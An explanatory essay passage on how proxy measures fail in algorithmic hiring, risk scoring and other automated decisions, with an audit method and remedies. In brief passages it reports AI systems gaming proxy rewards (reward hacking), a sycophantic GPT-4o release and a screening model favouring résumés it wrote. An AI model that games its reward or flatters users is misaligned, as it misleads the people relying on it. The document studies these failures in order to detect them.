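A screening model may also favour résumés it wrote itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the screening model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple countermeasures reduced the bias by more than half. If real employers' tools behave this way, applicants will have a reason to find out which model an employer uses, and those who write their own résumés will lose places to applicants who use that model.

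Applicants have already started to adapt. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelance website that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access wrote letters that fitted the advertised job more closely, and employers contacted them more often. But the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer replied fell by 51%. A tailored letter had been useful evidence partly because it took effort and skill to write. Employers began to rely more on reviews of past work, which newcomers don't have.

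### Interviews led by an AI

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested a more limited use of AI, in which a program asks the questions but people judge the answers. They worked with a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' question guide and told applicants it was an AI. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer.

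| Outcome, as a share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Most of the firm's recruiters had expected AI-led interviews to be of lower quality. The differences between the two groups are very unlikely to be due to chance, but retention rose because more people started work. By the paper's counts, 82% of those who started were still there a month later in both groups. The summary in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives a 6% advantage in retention among people who accepted an offer and started, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted, including those who never started. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revision of the paper, also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

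Consistency may explain some of the improvement. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, who more often ended interviews early. Recruiters also knew which interviews an AI had conducted and scored them higher, so some of the extra offers may reflect leniency. If so, it did little visible harm, since the extra hires stayed about as long as the others.

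In 5% of AI-led interviews, the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and 7% had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm.

The experiment is good evidence that an AI can collect useful information for a human decision, but not that an AI should rank or reject applicants, because the voice agent did neither. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent interview can reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job. The experiment covered customer service jobs, where speaking well is a large part of the work, so it provides little evidence about this danger in other jobs.

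### Vendors, employers and rejected applicants

An employer usually judges a screening tool by how much time it saves, how quickly it fills vacancies and how well the new staff do. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs and 100 of them would do the work well. A tool could reject 80 of those 100 and still send the employer 20 good applicants. All of the employer's measures would look excellent, because none of them counts the 80 good applicants who lost a chance at a job. Many of those 80 would never know that a program had rejected them.

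This creates a moral hazard for both the vendor and the employer. Customers pay the vendor for good hires and saved time, so the vendor has little reason to look for good applicants its tool rejected, and finding them might help someone sue. The employer could interview some of the rejected applicants, but it would pay for the interviews while those applicants got much of the benefit. Li and colleagues' results suggest that employers also miss out on good staff, which gives them some reason to check, but the loss is hard to notice if the people they hire are good enough.

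The vendor and the employer can also each deny responsibility for a mistake, the vendor by saying that the employer makes the decisions and the employer by saying that it relied on the vendor's expertise. If many employers use the same tool in the same way, it can repeat the same mistake about an applicant at each of them, whereas a second human recruiter might have disagreed with the first.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

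The leading American lawsuit over automated screening concerns this division of responsibility. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its recruiting platform, and all of them turned him down. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* describes a rejection that came in the middle of the night on a weekend, which convinced him that no person had read his application. He may be right, but an automatic rejection does not show that a model was biased, because the employer might have set a simple rule, such as a required qualification.

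Mobley's case relies mainly on "disparate impact", the legal principle that a practice can be discriminatory if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest of the case continue, on the theory that Workday might be acting as the employers' agent.

On 22 June 2026 the judge mostly rejected Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that key claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law can proceed, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the California claims include applicants and jobs in other states because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and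 ran the tools from its California headquarters. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday denies that its hiring tools discriminate. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the technology considers only job qualifications, not race, age or disability. This answer is incomplete, because the forecast of medical costs was biased even though it left out race. The plaintiffs argue that gaps in employment can act as a proxy for disability or illness. The case may eventually establish whether Workday's tools penalise such gaps and whether the gaps predict anything about performance.

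### California's law on automated dismissal

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on the output of an automated system. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, if an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel records. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system, and describe the worker's own data on request.

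National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absence. A reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on legally protected leave. The employer could not then use the software's result to dismiss her, though an employer may still dispute that it relied "primarily" on the software. Houston's teachers had no comparable way to check their scores.

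The act does not cover hiring. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would also have applied to hiring and promotion. Employees in California will therefore have a right to a human check before losing a job because of a software decision, but the act gives no such right to applicants whom software rejects. Applicants may never learn that software made the decision, whereas employees at least know what they have lost and can object.

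## How to detect a failing proxy

A single decision, such as one an employee challenges under California's new law, rarely reveals a failing proxy, because any prediction can be wrong by chance. An auditor has to check many cases against an audit measure, which is a separate measure of the goal that was not used to train or reward the system. The eight steps below begin with interviews and end with an experiment that may take years. Most use the same invented example.

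### Why the usual checks pass

A school district wants to find pupils who struggle with reading and offer them tutoring. It trains a model to predict which pupils class teachers will refer for help. Nobody acts on the scores during a trial year. The district then checks the scores of 100 pupils in small classes and 100 in crowded ones.

| | Small classes | Crowded classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a high score | 20 | 20 |
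| High scorers whom a teacher referred | 16 | 16 |
| Pupils with a low score | 80 | 80 |
| Low scorers whom a teacher referred | 4 | 4 |

If a high score counts as a prediction of referral, the model is right about 92 of the 100 pupils in each group. It is perfectly calibrated in both groups, giving high scorers an 80% chance of referral and low scorers a 5% chance. It also passes the usual fairness checks, because in each group it selects 20% of pupils, finds 80% of those whom teachers referred, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

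A system can pass all these checks only in special cases, such as this one, where teachers refer the same share of both groups. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach recount in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) how journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. An imperfect system can't satisfy both standards when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. But COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest, so neither standard tests whether arrests are a good measure of crime.

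A fairness check can also favour the more harmful option. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations in which a lender approved loans for two groups at equal rates. In many of them, people in the poorer group received loans they could not repay and ended up worse off than if the lender had turned them down.

### The theory behind an audit

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, explain these blind spots by dividing a predictive system into two models. The measurement model states how recorded data stand in for the goal, and the prediction model estimates that stand-in from the inputs:

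stand-in for G = F(inputs, past decisions, recorded outcomes)

prediction = P(inputs).

An auditor can use withheld data to test whether a model predicts its proxy accurately, by comparing each prediction with the recorded proxy value. The same data can't show whether the proxy matches the goal, because nobody recorded the goal. Most developers never write down their assumption that the two match, and use the proxy as if it were the goal. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgment that all make this assumption.

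They also describe five sources of error. One is a label that measures the goal badly, as when teachers overlook quiet pupils. The other four arise when decisions affect outcomes. Besides selective labels, like the missing results of untested heart patients, they are:

- **Selection bias:** past decisions left some kinds of people over- or under-represented in the data.
- **Intervention effects:** the help people received changed the outcome that the model learns from.
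- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Jacobs and Wallach borrow methods for testing F from psychology, education and political science. They first check reliability, or whether similar inputs give similar results at different times. They then divide construct validity into seven aspects, each of which suggests a question about the reading scores.

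| Aspect of validity | Question about the reading scores |
|---|---|
| Face | Do pupils known to read well get low scores? |
| Content | Does a referral reflect all of a pupil's reading problems, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with an established reading test? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores vary with behaviour more than reading ability does? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict which pupils later struggle with history textbooks? |
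| Hypothesis | Do the scores rise after a long school closure, as reading problems probably would? |
| Consequential | Do teachers change whom they refer once tutoring depends on it? |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so an audit can't reduce it to a single pass mark.

### Step 1: Trace the path from the goal to the label

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues tells organisations to list every algorithm they use, including simple scoring rules, and to write down what each one should predict and what it actually predicts. This takes only documents and interviews, but the people using a system may not know what it predicts. In the playbook's example, a hospital manager says that a program predicts "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts cost. In another entry, a clinic wants software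 to predict which patients will choose to miss appointments, but the label also counts patients who had no way of getting there.

In the reading example, a pupil struggles, and the teacher notices, decides a referral is worthwhile, and fills in a form. A step is suspect if some pupils are less likely to pass it for reasons unrelated to reading. For example, a teacher with 35 pupils has less time to notice a quiet one than a teacher with 18.

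An auditor can use the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier research on child welfare. The auditor imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what could still go wrong. For example, a model that predicted every referral correctly would still miss pupils whose teachers had not noticed a problem.

The written path may leave out a step that nobody knows about. Writing the path down also doesn't resolve disagreement about the goal. Manheim warns that a committee whose members want different things may have no coherent goal to measure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that reporting every available metric doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which metric matters most.

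### Step 2: Hold the score fixed and compare groups

This step needs an audit measure for people at every score level and a record of each person's group. Suppose the district gives all 200 pupils the same short reading test.

| | Small classes | Crowded classes |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers who failed the reading test | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Low scorers who failed the reading test | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

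Among pupils with low scores, those in crowded classes are five times as likely to be struggling readers as those in small classes. Tutoring every high scorer would reach 16 of the 20 struggling readers in small classes but only 18 of the 38 in crowded ones. A gap as large as the one among low scorers would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times, but the gap among high scorers could easily be due to chance. An auditor who tested only the pupils selected for tutoring would therefore probably miss the problem.

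For a finer score, the playbook recommends a graph. The auditor ranks people by score along the horizontal axis, plots each group's average on the audit measure, and looks for a gap between the lines, especially near the decision cut-off. The researchers used this method to expose the medical-cost algorithm. It is best to use several audit measures, because even blood pressure is recorded only for patients who come in.

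The auditor should measure the outcome before the system's decisions can change it. If pupils who score high for predicted reading difficulty receive tutoring before their reading is tested, the tutoring would improve their reading and make their scores look too high. Obermeyer and colleagues faced this problem because the care programme might have improved the health of the high-scoring patients who joined it, and they ran several checks to rule out a large effect.

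Which errors matter most depends on the decision. The playbook describes a study, at one medical centre, of the rule that emergency departments use to decide who is seen first. A quick look at a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, so the researchers concentrated on missed emergencies. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the researchers searched patients' records for them. The existing rule caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

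Organisations often have no record of people's race. The playbook suggests estimating it from surnames and addresses, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that inferring such characteristics is likely to cause harm even when done carefully. Estimates used only to compare large groups are easier to defend than ones that label individuals, but errors in them make any gap look smaller. If the district had put a fifth of each group's low scorers in the wrong group, the gap of 20 percentage points would have looked like 12.

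The comparison also misses errors that affect both groups equally. If every teacher overlooked quiet pupils, and both kinds of class had the same number of them, the two groups could match despite the error.

### Step 3: Look for strange predictors

An auditor who can see the model's inputs can list the ones that move the score most. An input is a warning sign if it affects whether somebody records the outcome but has no sensible connection with the outcome itself, like sinusitis and colonoscopies in the stroke model. In the reading example, it would be suspicious if a pupil in a small class got a higher score than a pupil with the same marks in a larger one, since small classes don't make children read worse.

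A predictor can be useful without causing what it predicts. Nicotine-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. The auditor should therefore ask whether the proxy has any plausible link to the goal other than through the way the data were recorded.

The playbook advises auditors to focus on what an algorithm predicts instead of which inputs it uses, since leaving out race did not prevent bias in the cost algorithm. The inputs can still give clues about the label, but sensible inputs don't show that the label is sound, because they can carry the same error. For example, a pupil's past referrals would look like an excellent predictor of reading problems even if they shared the label's error.

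### Step 4: Retrain on other labels

If the organisation holds other outcomes for the same people, an auditor can train one model on each outcome and compare whom they select. Obermeyer and colleagues state the test for two models with scores R and R′, each selecting the same number of people:

P(Black | R above the cut-off) = P(Black | R′ above the cut-off).

A large difference means the choice of label affects who gets help, even if the models are about equally accurate. In the reading example, a model trained on test results might select 14 pupils from small classes and 26 from crowded ones, instead of 20 from each. Two analyses from 2025 and 2026 used this kind of comparison to study the cost algorithm.

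Guerdan and colleagues describe a related method called outcome cross-validation, in which the auditor trains a model on one outcome and checks how well it predicts the others. For example, a child-welfare agency may record whether it confirmed an allegation of abuse, whether it placed the child in foster care, and whether the child later went to hospital. A model that predicts foster care well but hospital visits badly may have learned to predict the agency's usual decisions instead of the danger to children.

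Neither method shows which label is right, and both can miss an error that all the labels share. The most informative outcomes are therefore those that different people recorded for different reasons. A hospital record, for example, depends much less on the agency's own judgment than a foster placement or a confirmed allegation does.

### Step 5: Feed it inputs that should score badly

An auditor who can run the model can test it on invented cases without any outcome data. The nonsense essays that fooled ETS's engine are a clear example. For the reading model, the auditor could invent a fluent reader who disrupts lessons and a quiet pupil who can barely read. If the fluent reader gets the higher score, the model has partly learned which children teachers want removed from class. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) applies stress tests to the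 evaluators that score AI systems.

Another test is to change something that shouldn't affect the result and check whether the result changes. Jacobs and Wallach describe a fault in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that measured monthly income over periods that began when a person made a claim. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits. Developers could have found the fault before launch by running the same claimant through the system with different starting dates.

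The main weakness of auditing is that auditors find only the failures they think to test for. They may also find failures that never occur in real use, so a bad result should lead to a search for similar cases among real people.

### Step 6: Look for bunching and divergence

Where a reward or penalty depends on a threshold, the auditor needs the full distribution of results, because an average can hide what happens near the threshold. For example, a hospital with a four-hour limit might normally discharge about 50 emergency patients in each ten-minute band of waiting time, but 140 in the last band before the limit and 15 in the next. The staff are clearly responding to the limit, but the pattern doesn't show whether they hurried, as intended, or altered the times. In England, a survey of patients supplied the second measure needed to raise doubts about the recorded times.

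The auditor should also track the proxy and the audit measure over several years. If referrals fall by a third and the district announces that fewer pupils need help, but reading test results stay flat, teachers may have stopped filling in forms. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give a real example from navigation apps, which tried to shorten each driver's journey. Research they cite found that the apps had increased the average journey time and sent much more traffic down residential streets. A company that checked only whether each driver got the fastest available route would have missed both problems.

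A flat audit measure doesn't prove that the proxy has failed. Reading might have declined without the tutoring, or the test might be too crude to detect an improvement.

### Step 7: Run placebo tests

A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none. Rothstein, for example, tested whether teachers appeared to affect what their pupils had learned the year before. An auditor of a tutoring programme could compare tutored and untutored pupils on a test they sat before the tutoring began. If the tutored pupils were already ahead, the programme can't have caused that part of the difference.

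Two measures should be related only as much as the things they measure, a principle Jacobs and Wallach call discriminant validity. Among pupils with the same result on the reading test, the referral score should be only weakly related to detentions. If high scorers had three times as many detentions as low scorers, the score would probably be measuring behaviour as well as reading.

It is hard to know how strong the relationship should be. Children who can't follow a lesson may misbehave as a result, and a single test won't capture all their reading problems. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of SAS's value-added software, which gave consistently lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-White pupils, poorer pupils and pupils still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think bias is a far more likely explanation than more effective teachers avoiding those schools. They may be right,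 but the correlation fits both explanations.

An auditor who runs many placebo tests should expect false alarms. With 20 tests at the usual 5% level, about one will fail on average by chance even if nothing is wrong. A test may also pass only because the sample was too small to show a problem.

### Step 8: Keep a random group outside the system

The strongest evidence comes from leaving a random group out of the optimisation and following both groups for years. A video site could give some users a feed ranked without using watch time, then ask both groups a year later whether they were glad of the time they spent watching. If the optimised group watches more but is no happier with the time spent, the proxy has failed.

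A random group also shows what would have happened without the system's help, which ordinary records cannot. Suppose 80% of a certain kind of pupil would fail the reading test without tutoring, but only 40% with it. A model trained on tutored pupils will estimate their risk at 40% and may stop recommending such pupils for tutoring. Guerdan and colleagues cite research showing that this mistake is worst for the high-risk people who respond best to help.

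The groups have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% level, when the outcome has a standard deviation of σ, each group needs roughly

n = 16σ² / d²

people. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation requires 1,600 people in each group, and one half as large requires 6,400.

Withholding help from people who probably need it is hard to justify unless there are too few places for everyone. One of the playbook's partners found a way to collect missing outcomes without withholding help. It trained a model to predict high blood sugar using only patients who had been tested, applied it to the untested, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest predicted risk. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The kits can reveal undiagnosed diabetes in the patients who receive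 them, but not in those the model wrongly rates as low risk.

Random groups also miss effects that reach everyone. Drivers without a navigation app still sit in the traffic it creates.

### Limits of auditing

Without an independent measure of the goal, analysis cannot reveal the size of the gap between label and goal. In Y = G + b(x) + e, adding 5 to G and subtracting 5 from b leaves every label unchanged. The district's records would look the same whether 20 or 38 pupils in the crowded classes were struggling, as long as teachers referred the same 20. The playbook therefore says that no automatic check can discover a wrong label, and that a person has to state what the algorithm should have predicted.

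An auditor without such a measure can still use what Guerdan and colleagues call sensitivity analysis, which means calculating how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. If every referral is justified and teachers overlook a share k of struggling readers, the true number is 20/(1 − k). The crowded classes would have at least 25 struggling readers if their teachers overlooked at least one in five. This doesn't show how many they overlooked, but the district can judge whether one in five is believable. Researchers can also test a method on artificial data for which they know the true value of the goal, but Guerdan and colleagues warn that this leads to overconfidence if real errors differ from the invented ones.

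An audit measure is itself a proxy. Write it as M = G + m + noise, where m is its own systematic error, and let Δ stand for the difference between two groups with the same score. If the model is calibrated to the label in both groups, then ΔG = −Δb, and the gap that the auditor sees is

ΔM = ΔG + Δm = Δm − Δb.

If M has the same systematic error as the label, the gap is zero and the system passes. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of comparing COMPAS with another risk score that also relies on arrests. The two would probably agree, which would give a false sense of security. The same problem arises when one language model checks another that was trained on similar judgments. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to language models used as judges.

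Goodhart's law applies to audit measures too. If the district began judging schools by the short reading test, the test would become less useful for checking the referrals. Manheim notes that hiding or randomising the choice of measure can limit this, but makes the process somewhat less fair and transparent.

Outside auditors often can't see the label, the training data or what the system is built to maximise. Obermeyer and colleagues say that researchers in this position can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. The full disclosure that Rambachan and colleagues propose would remove the guesswork. But an article from Brookings, an American research institute, argues that regulators can audit an algorithm from its scores alone once they have defined what it should predict, and that companies can then keep their trade secrets.

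An outsider with each pupil's reading score and test result could find the gap between 5% and 25% without inspecting the model. But the outsider could not tell whether the label or a shortage of data from crowded classes had caused the gap, and those faults need different repairs. An organisation may also be reluctant to release results for each pupil, and if it releases only summaries, it can choose the flattering ones. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare this to greenwashing, in which companies publish the environmental figures on which they do well. An auditor can guard against such selection by naming the audit measure before seeing any results.

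## What reduces the harm, and when to leave the decision to people

If an audit finds a gap between the label and the goal, the organisation can repair the system or stop using it. It first needs to know whether the gap comes from honest error or moral hazard, because a repair that works on one may do little about the other.

### A better label

Training on a label closer to the goal corrects the error at its source. The best evidence comes from the medical-cost algorithm, where a new label removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. That repair was cheap because the data already included diagnoses. More often, someone has to pay to collect the missing outcomes, for example by giving every pupil a reading test. The organisation pays for this while much of the benefit goes to the people it misjudged, so it may not collect the data unless it is required to.

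Sometimes a better label already exists. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, a review of algorithms in American criminal justice, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) suggest training crime-risk tools on serious rather than minor offences, because police have less discretion over whom to arrest for serious ones. The tools could also use convictions instead of arrests, but 90% to 95% of convictions come from plea bargains, so they depend partly on how well a defendant's lawyer negotiates.

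They also argue that a model can correct for bad records if it knows a person's race. Suppose half the arrests of minority residents in a city are false, and none of the arrests of White residents are. A model that knows defendants' race can learn that a past arrest is weaker evidence against a minority defendant. This works if the model is trained to predict a reliably recorded outcome, such as whether the defendant missed a court date. If it is trained to predict future arrests, it will learn to predict the false ones too. American discrimination law also restricts this use of race.

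### Several metrics instead of one

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, arguing that it is harder to game them all at once. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and integrity. Another is the Japanese company SoftBank, which measured performance over three time horizons.

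The multitask model shows why basing a bonus on more parts of a job can help. If seven parts are equally valuable, the best bonus based on one of them achieves a seventh of the possible gain, while the best bonus based equally on four achieves four sevenths.

However, a bonus is a single sum, so the firm still has to combine the seven criteria. If it publishes a fixed weighting, the slate becomes one metric again, and lawyers will work on whichever criterion earns the most for the least effort. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing a slate to a single score for this reason. A partner can follow that advice by reading all seven results and using judgment, though this risks favouritism. A ranking program that consistently puts some posts above others in effect gives each post a single score, so it can't follow the advice.

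Their proposal therefore works better for the people who supervise a system than for the system itself. A video site could train its ranking on watch time but have managers check surveys, complaints and long-term use before launching a new version. The evidence for the proposal is thin, because Thomas and Uminsky take both examples from a 2009 article in *Harvard Business Review* and give no figures on whether gaming fell.

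### Weaker optimisation

Another remedy is to optimise the proxy less aggressively. Developers of language models can cap how far training moves a model from its original behaviour, or stop training early. In the reward-model experiments, true quality rose and then fell, so stopping at the peak would have kept all the gain. But to find the peak, developers need a measure of quality other than the proxy.

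The effect of such a limit on quality depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In the earlier example, choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers instead of a thousand roughly halves expected quality if the errors are normally distributed, but nearly doubles it if they are heavy-tailed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. If designers limit a system's capabilities enough, some proxy will leave them better off than they are now, however little information they can give the system about what they want. The theorem does not show how to find that proxy.

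A quantilizer limits optimisation by choosing at random among good options. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in this situation and the probability of each.
2. Sort the actions by their expected score on the proxy.
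3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the base probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a, and c(a) a cost that the proxy leaves out. The quantilizer never takes an action with a probability above γ(a)/q, so

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of acting on the base distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions a person might take is disastrous but gets the highest score. A system that maximises the score takes it every time, whereas the quantilizer takes it, on average, at most once in 1,000 decisions.

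This protection lowers quality when the proxy is sound. If a quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of the thousand answers, expected quality is about 1.2 with normal errors, roughly half what the top-scoring answer gives. With heavy-tailed errors, it is about 1.3, roughly double what the top-scoring answer gives.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. Each decision can make a harmful action ten times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, so over ten decisions a particular harmful sequence could become ten billion times as likely. The quantilizer's safety guarantee also assumes that ordinary behaviour is fairly safe. The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains that designers may forget to rule out some failures, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

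Many of the failures in health care and hiring are common mistakes of this kind. A quantilizer based on recruiters' usual choices would still pass over many of the people recruiters pass over. It protects against unusual actions that score highly, but not against a label that is wrong about ordinary cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, also notes that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward.

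### Secret and rotating measures

People can't easily game a measure they don't know about. Gaming can be easy when they do know, as with the COMPAS questionnaire, which asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal" (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023, *Against Predictive Optimization*). Most people can guess which answer looks better, and the developer acknowledges that some may fake their answers.

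Keeping a formula secret conflicts with due process. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the American constitution gives defendants the right to confront their accusers, and a defence lawyer can't question a formula she can't see. The Houston court objected to secret teacher ratings for a similar reason. Secrecy is easier to defend for a measure that audits the system and doesn't decide anyone's job or liberty.

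An organisation can also publish several measures and choose one at random each year. But if a district draws one of three announced tests, a teacher who cares only about her average result will prepare as if all three counted equally. Rotation then has the same weakness as a fixed weighting, although it costs less because the district gives only one test. School exams are a reasonable compromise because the syllabus is public, the questions stay secret until the day, and pupils can appeal against their marks.

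### Surveys, long trials and the people affected

A survey can record what people want on reflection. Reordering tweets by users' stated preferences reduced hostile content, but few people answer surveys. A long trial that keeps a random group of users outside the system gives stronger evidence, but the company running it may not publish or act on a result that would cost it money.

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a planner who can give out help now or collect more data first. More data improves the predictions, but some of the people most at risk may be harmed in the meantime. In the model, acting early can be better when inequality is high or the budget is large.

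Metrics also leave out problems that nobody thought to measure. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that companies can't foresee everything users will experience, so they can't know in advance which metrics will capture it. Two earlier cases support this: a teacher in Lowell noticed the faulty essay scores, and expert testers told OpenAI that the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, so such reports do little good unless someone has the authority to act on them.

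Consulting the people affected before a system is launched can reveal how they are likely to respond to it. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how many years each patient would gain from a transplant. It failed partly because the predictions were inaccurate, and partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys. Consultation takes time, though, and can favour well-organised groups.

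### Making the deployer pay for mistakes

Liability, appeals and payment rules act directly on moral hazard. Suppose a wrongful refusal of care saves an insurer S. A share a of wrongly refused patients appeal and win, and the insurer must then pay for their care plus a penalty P. Its expected gain from each wrongful refusal is

(1 − a)S − aP,

which is negative only if

P > S(1 − a)/a.

A right of appeal does little by itself to deter wrongful refusals when few patients use it. If one wrongly refused patient in 100 appeals and wins, the penalty has to exceed 99 times the cost of the care to make wrongful refusal unprofitable. If a regulator also inspects refusals at random, so that one wrongful refusal in five is discovered, a penalty of just over four times the cost is enough.

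Liability can't correct a mistake that people don't know they are making. Doctors had strong legal reasons to avoid missing heart attacks, but they still left many high-risk patients untested. A large penalty could also push an insurer to approve useless treatment.

Appeals cost money too, because someone has to explain each decision and review the objections. Wang and colleagues argue that a proper appeals system would use up much of the saving that makes automation attractive. As an example of what can happen without one, they cite the Netherlands, where an automated welfare system led to false accusations of fraud against 30,000 parents, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

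Buyers could demand evidence before they pay, but they often can't judge it. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that vendors usually know more about a tool than the public agencies that buy it. American regulators require trials of a new medicine before it goes on sale, but when the two economists wrote in 2021, no similar rule existed for algorithms.

### The argument against predictive optimisation

All these remedies assume that the system is worth repairing. Wang and colleagues argue that people should presume the opposite for one large class of systems, which they call "predictive optimisation". These systems use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes, and the predictions are used to make decisions about those individuals. COMPAS and the medical-cost algorithm fit the definition. An essay-scoring engine and a résumé filter trained only on recruiters' decisions do not, because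 they imitate past judgments instead of predicting an outcome.

Their argument has four premises:

1. The public has accepted these systems because their developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A system must keep those promises to be legitimate, though that may not be enough.
2. Seven problems arise from the ordinary steps of building and using such a system. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. The label differs from the goal. The training data differ from the cases the system will face. Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Errors fall unevenly on different groups. People can't effectively challenge the results. People also change their behaviour in response to the system.
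3. All seven problems appear in practice. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of the most consequential. They found at least partial evidence of every problem in every system.
4. Technical changes can't remove these problems without giving up what makes the approach attractive. A developer could run experiments to learn whom a programme helps, for example, but would lose the advantage of a cheap model trained on existing records.

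They conclude that new systems will probably have the same problems, so developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, and their website lists 27 questions for developers to answer. At present, critics have to show that each system is harmful. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) also proposes questions, based on theories of validity, for deciding whether a predictive tool is justified.

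The third premise is weaker than it looks. The evidence is only partial for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and problem, and some of it comes from similar systems. The researchers also chose important, well-documented systems, which may have attracted more criticism than most. Even strong evidence that a problem exists does not show how large it is.

The first premise leaves out a comparison with whatever the system replaced. A system can break its developer's promises and still make better decisions than its predecessor. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, but they think better alternatives often exist.

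One alternative is a partial lottery, which chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Another is a set of simple categories that people can understand and debate. The United States gave the first COVID-19 vaccines to categories such as older people and health workers. A ranking by predicted risk of death could have used more information about each person. But it would have left out the view that health workers had earned priority by putting themselves in danger, and people could not have predicted when their turn would come.

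### How well judges decide

Ludwig and Mullainathan agree that algorithms in criminal justice have a poor record, and that many have been no more accurate than people or have had no effect on outcomes. But they blame bad construction and weak regulation, and argue that human decisions contain similar errors that are harder to see.

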